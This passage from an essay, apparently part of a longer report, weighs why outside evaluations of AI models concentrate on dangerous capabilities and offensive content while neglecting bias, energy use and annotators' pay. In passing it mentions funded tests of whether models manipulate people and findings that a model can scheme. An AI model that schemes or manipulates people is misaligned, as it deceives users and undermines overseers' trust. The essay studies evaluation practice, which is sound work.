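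DeepSeek is an exception, with open models but no environmental evaluations, so access makes this work possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. The zeros for labour have a different cause, since a model's parameters don't show what its annotators earned. Outsiders do study annotators' pay, as WageIndicator did in Kenya, but they usually survey workers who can't name the model they worked on, so these surveys don't appear in a count of evaluations of particular models.

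Limited access is therefore a fairly good explanation for the lack of outside work on energy use and costs, but a poor one for gaps in testing for bias or offensive content, since outsiders can do that testing with the public version of a model.

Access may matter more for the deepest tests. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. None of the specialist evaluators that get versions without safeguards, or versions from the middle of training, focuses on discrimination. Developers don't publish the requests they refuse, so outsiders can't tell whether they turned away researchers who study discrimination or none applied. The White House kept new American models from AISI for weeks in 2026, which shows that losing access can delay tests, but not that access determines which risks an evaluator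 chooses.

### Expertise

People write tests for dangers they know about. The clearest evidence comes from local tests. A filter that did well on an English benchmark missed most of the Taiwanese scams that a Taiwanese team included in its test, and African researchers wrote tests for political rumours and hate speech that developers elsewhere had not covered. Someone without training in virology could not have written SecureBio's questions. In these cases it is close to proven that who wrote the test affected which risks it measured, because other capable evaluators could have tested for the same risks and didn't.

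Expertise may affect developers in the same way. The review by Rauh and colleagues had sixteen authors, all of whom worked at Google DeepMind, and Google has the highest average score of any developer in the social-impact study, 1.30. xAI scored 0 in all seven categories for all three of its releases. A company with many researchers who study social harms will probably test for more of those harms and write more about the results. But the company chose to hire those researchers, so its expertise could be a result of its priorities rather than their cause.

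*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) states that most AI development teams have no dedicated safety experts. An interviewee at a non-profit told Reuel and colleagues that there were too few researchers to evaluate social impacts. A shortage of experts plausibly explains why a small developer leaves things out, but not why the largest companies do. Anthropic averaged 0 for environmental reporting across nine releases, and a company with staff costs of more than $1 million per employee can afford someone who can estimate carbon emissions.

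### Funders' priorities

Funders can get new tests built. Founders Pledge paid the research organisation Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month project to test whether models manipulate people, and paid FAR.AI to develop more of these tests. Both organisations were working for the EU AI Office, which needed a way to measure manipulation before its enforcement powers began in August. Without the grants, some of these tests would probably not have existed by then.

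This example also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of funding. European law created the need for the tests, a charity paid for them, and private organisations supplied the experts. The work might not have happened if any of the three had been missing, so it makes little sense to single one out as responsible.

The risks already being measured can also affect who works on what. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* suggests that a popular benchmark may influence what funders support, what companies red-team and which failures regulators notice. If a foundation funds cybersecurity tests and many such tests exist, the foundation may have created the interest in them or followed it.

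In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht raises the concern that many prominent evaluators get money from the same sources as policy organisations that campaign for governments to rely on evaluations. The funders may sincerely believe in both. But if the campaigns succeed, the law will require the kinds of tests that these evaluators already know how to run, and the choices of a few funders will continue to shape testing long after their grants end.

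There is good evidence that some tests exist because funders paid for them, including the agent benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded in 2024. The evidence that funders cause other risks to go unmeasured is weak. That would happen only if their funding drew away researchers who would otherwise have studied those risks, and nobody has shown how often it does.

### Legal and commercial pressure

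Companies have reasons to test for harms that could lose them customers or mean they had broken a law, and to keep quiet about results that would only embarrass them. In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues asked ten people about this, five from for-profit companies and five from universities, non-profits and a civil society group.

An employee of one company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another company employee thought firms had stopped reporting environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. A university researcher said companies pay attention to toxic language because they already manage it as a risk to their reputation. Bias and unequal performance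 are less closely tied to reputation. This would explain why sensitive content is the best-reported category overall.

Developers' publications are consistent with these accounts. Scores for environmental reporting fell from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in 2025, although some developers had already shown that such reporting was possible. After adjustment for country, year and other factors, universities and non-profits, which have less to sell, had roughly four times the odds of companies of reporting their environmental impact in more detail. However, they also release fewer and usually smaller models, so they have less to lose by reporting it.

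Strauss and colleagues found a similar decline in companies' research papers on bias. In one version of their abstract, they write that "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". In another, they report the decline without this explanation. The second version is safer, because we can't tell from a count of papers why researchers wrote fewer of them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence for any of the five pathways, because insiders describe their employers' motives. But the researchers interviewed only ten people, seven of them in the United States, and found them through their own contacts. The interviewers also showed them charts of the declines before asking for an explanation, which encourages people to come up with one.

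Most of this evidence concerns what companies publish, and a company could measure its emissions every month without releasing the figures. Commercial pressure very likely affects what the public learns about social impacts. It probably also affects which tests companies run, but the main evidence for that is one employee's remark.

### Ease of publication

Some tests are much easier to turn into a paper than others. A researcher can write a benchmark of a few hundred prompts, have software grade the answers and compare twenty models within weeks. Studying whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it would take many participants and perhaps a year. Someone who needs publications to get a job has a strong reason to choose the benchmark.

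The 210 benchmarks fit this pattern. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that current benchmarks mostly use fixed prompts "optimized for ease of measurement", and 89% of them evaluate models on data fixed in advance. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* similarly finds that safety tests are either easy to create but static, or adaptive but expensive.

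This evidence is circumstantial, because evaluators have other reasons to choose cheap tests. Companies also rely on benchmarks in system cards, which don't have to pass peer review, so low cost and speed must matter even without pressure to publish. Nobody seems to have compared the papers that conferences accept with those they reject, or asked evaluators which projects they gave up because the results would have come too slowly.

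Where work is published affects how well a risk appears to be covered. Reuel and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, so a careful investigation by a union or a newspaper could not count as a third-party evaluation unless it also became an academic paper or a public ranking. Some of the missing work on labour may exist where AI evaluation researchers don't look.

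### Other explanations for the gaps

The pattern of testing might depend less on who does the work than on how hard each risk is to measure. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and labour, which lack reliable methods, and one company evaluator described designing new ones as "incredibly time consuming". But difficulty can't explain the fall in environmental reporting unless energy use became harder to measure after 2022.

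It explains the decline in reporting on bias even less well. A university researcher told the interviewers that bias depends on context and that "there are no evals" for it. Yet the same study counted 29 outside evaluations of bias in Anthropic's models alone, and bias was the main subject of early safety datasets. The researcher may have meant that none of the existing tests are good. For that to explain the decline, companies' standards must have risen as their reporting fell, which is possible, though this explanation favours the companies.

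People may also test more for the risks they consider most severe. An institute that has the resources for only one new test can reasonably test for pandemic risks rather than stereotypes, and under its own rules OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could cause severe harm. Severity probably explains much of the attention to dangerous capabilities. It doesn't explain why sensitive content comes first among social impacts, since few people would say that offensive text is worse than unequal medical advice or leaks of private information.

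The division of labour can also affect which risks are considered severe, because somebody has to make that judgment. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes how Google DeepMind identifies risks and decides what to measure, guided by the company's own principles and two internal councils. Nobody has compared its choices with those of a council of Kenyan doctors or American warehouse workers. Such a council might produce a different list, though it might also agree about pandemics.

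Popularity is another possible explanation. Reuel and colleagues found that American models received the most outside testing, followed by Chinese ones, and think this is mainly because people use those models most. Their counts support this explanation for the number of tests, since Google's models had about five times as many outside evaluations as EleutherAI's. But popularity explains much less about which risks evaluators choose. Sensitive content was the largest category for all five developers in the table above, at 39% to 65% of evaluations, and none of the five had any evaluations on labour.

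Sensitive content's lead may come partly from how the researchers searched. They used five search terms for it, including the very broad word "harm", and only two for labour. A paper about harm from biased hiring advice could have been wrongly listed under sensitive content, although the people who scored the sources should have caught most of these errors.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and existing data can't determine how much each contributes. The table lists the data that would help most.

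| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Access | Dates when developers granted or refused access, matched to the tests that followed |
| Expertise | An organisation's tests before and after it hired specialists in a new risk |
| Funders' priorities | Rejected grant applications as well as successful ones, sorted by risk |
| Legal and commercial pressure | Tests that companies ran but did not publish, before and after a new law |
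| Ease of publication | Papers that conferences rejected and projects that researchers abandoned |
| Difficulty of measurement | The cost and reliability of the best available test for each risk |
| Severity | Rankings of risks by varied groups who don't know how often each is tested |
| Popularity | Use of each model by country and language |

Companies, funders and conferences already hold much of this information but keep it private. A change in the law may be the most practical way to test whether some risks go unmeasured because they are hard to measure. If one jurisdiction required developers to report energy use and they all did so within months, difficulty could not have been the main obstacle. If a similar requirement for privacy produced only vague statements, that would suggest that the methods are lacking.

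### The case for concentration

Having only a few organisations do evaluations can have advantages. Few people can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous virus, and spreading them across twenty organisations might leave none with enough experts to do the job well. More people would also see dangerous test questions.

Concentration also makes it easier to agree on standards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same outside evaluators work for several developers, so they can apply the same methods to competing models. The government institutes also share methods. For example, AISI lists advice from Singapore's institute on testing a complete AI product instead of only the model inside it. Such cooperation is easier among ten institutes than among several hundred research groups.

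The lack of standards is a problem. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. A non-profit interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that developers can't solve this in-house and need agreement across the field. A doctoral student who develops evaluations wanted governments to work on standards with technical experts, but warned that the experts shouldn't necessarily come from companies, which might end up writing their own rules.

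Concentrating experts in one team finds more dangers only if they gain enough from working together. Suppose a team of ten experts would miss a danger 30% of the time. If they split into five independent pairs and each pair would miss it 80% of the time, all five pairs would miss it 33% of the time, so the single team does slightly better. But if each pair would miss it only 60% of the time, all five would miss it just 8% of the time, and splitting up is much safer.

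Testing for biological weapons risks may require several specialists working together, whereas one person with the right background can often spot insults and scams that a large team has missed. Teams also need to be independent of each other. Those that trained in the same place, use the same software and read the same threat models will tend to miss the same things, so adding more of them gains very little.

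This argument supports concentration for some risks, but not the present distribution as a whole. A shortage of virologists does not justify having so few people study discrimination. Shared standards are also risky, because if a standard leaves out a harm, everyone's results will leave it out too.

### Alarming results as advertising

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually see themselves as a check on AI companies. In an essay that discusses OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argues that the most alarming evaluation results can also help the companies. A finding that a model could assist with a cyberattack implies that it is very good at programming, and a finding that it can scheme makes its developer's claims to be approaching human-level AI more convincing. Developers can encourage such results by choosing whom to give access to and what to feature in their system cards.

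Evaluators who want attention from journalists and social media also have more reason to show that a model *can* do something than to measure how often it does. Leicht thinks a frightening behaviour makes almost as good a story if it happens 1% of the time as if it happens 50% of the time. Knowing how often it happens is often more useful for deciding whether to release the model.

Leicht's argument fits the evidence on social impacts. A high score for dangerous biology is bad news, but it also makes the model sound clever. Developers publish least about subjects such as carbon emissions and annotators' pay, where bad results embarrass the company without making its product seem impressive. However, much the same pattern would appear if developers chose what to report by how severe the risk is, and Leicht offers no data to distinguish the two explanations.

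Alarming results can also cost a company money. OpenAI's rules required it to add stronger safeguards when a model crossed one of its cybersecurity thresholds, and safeguards that refuse too many requests annoy paying customers. A company that wanted only publicity from frightening scores would avoid rules that required it to act on them. Leicht's complaint that worrying results had no effect on releases is also weaker now than when he wrote it, because OpenAI has since changed at least one model in response to an outside evaluator's findings.

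Leicht is more concerned about evaluators' credibility. If they repeatedly publish frightening results and companies then release the models without visible harm, opponents of regulation will say the evaluators raised false alarms. He suggests that each evaluation end with a clear recommendation, from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all, and state whether the danger concerns this model or future ones. Someone other than the evaluator could make the recommendation.

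Outsiders could check the advertising claim if developers listed every evaluation they received, including those missing from the system card. If developers mostly left out unflattering results on subjects such as bias and kept frightening ones about capabilities, Leicht would have a much stronger case. If they left out both equally often, severity would be the better explanation.
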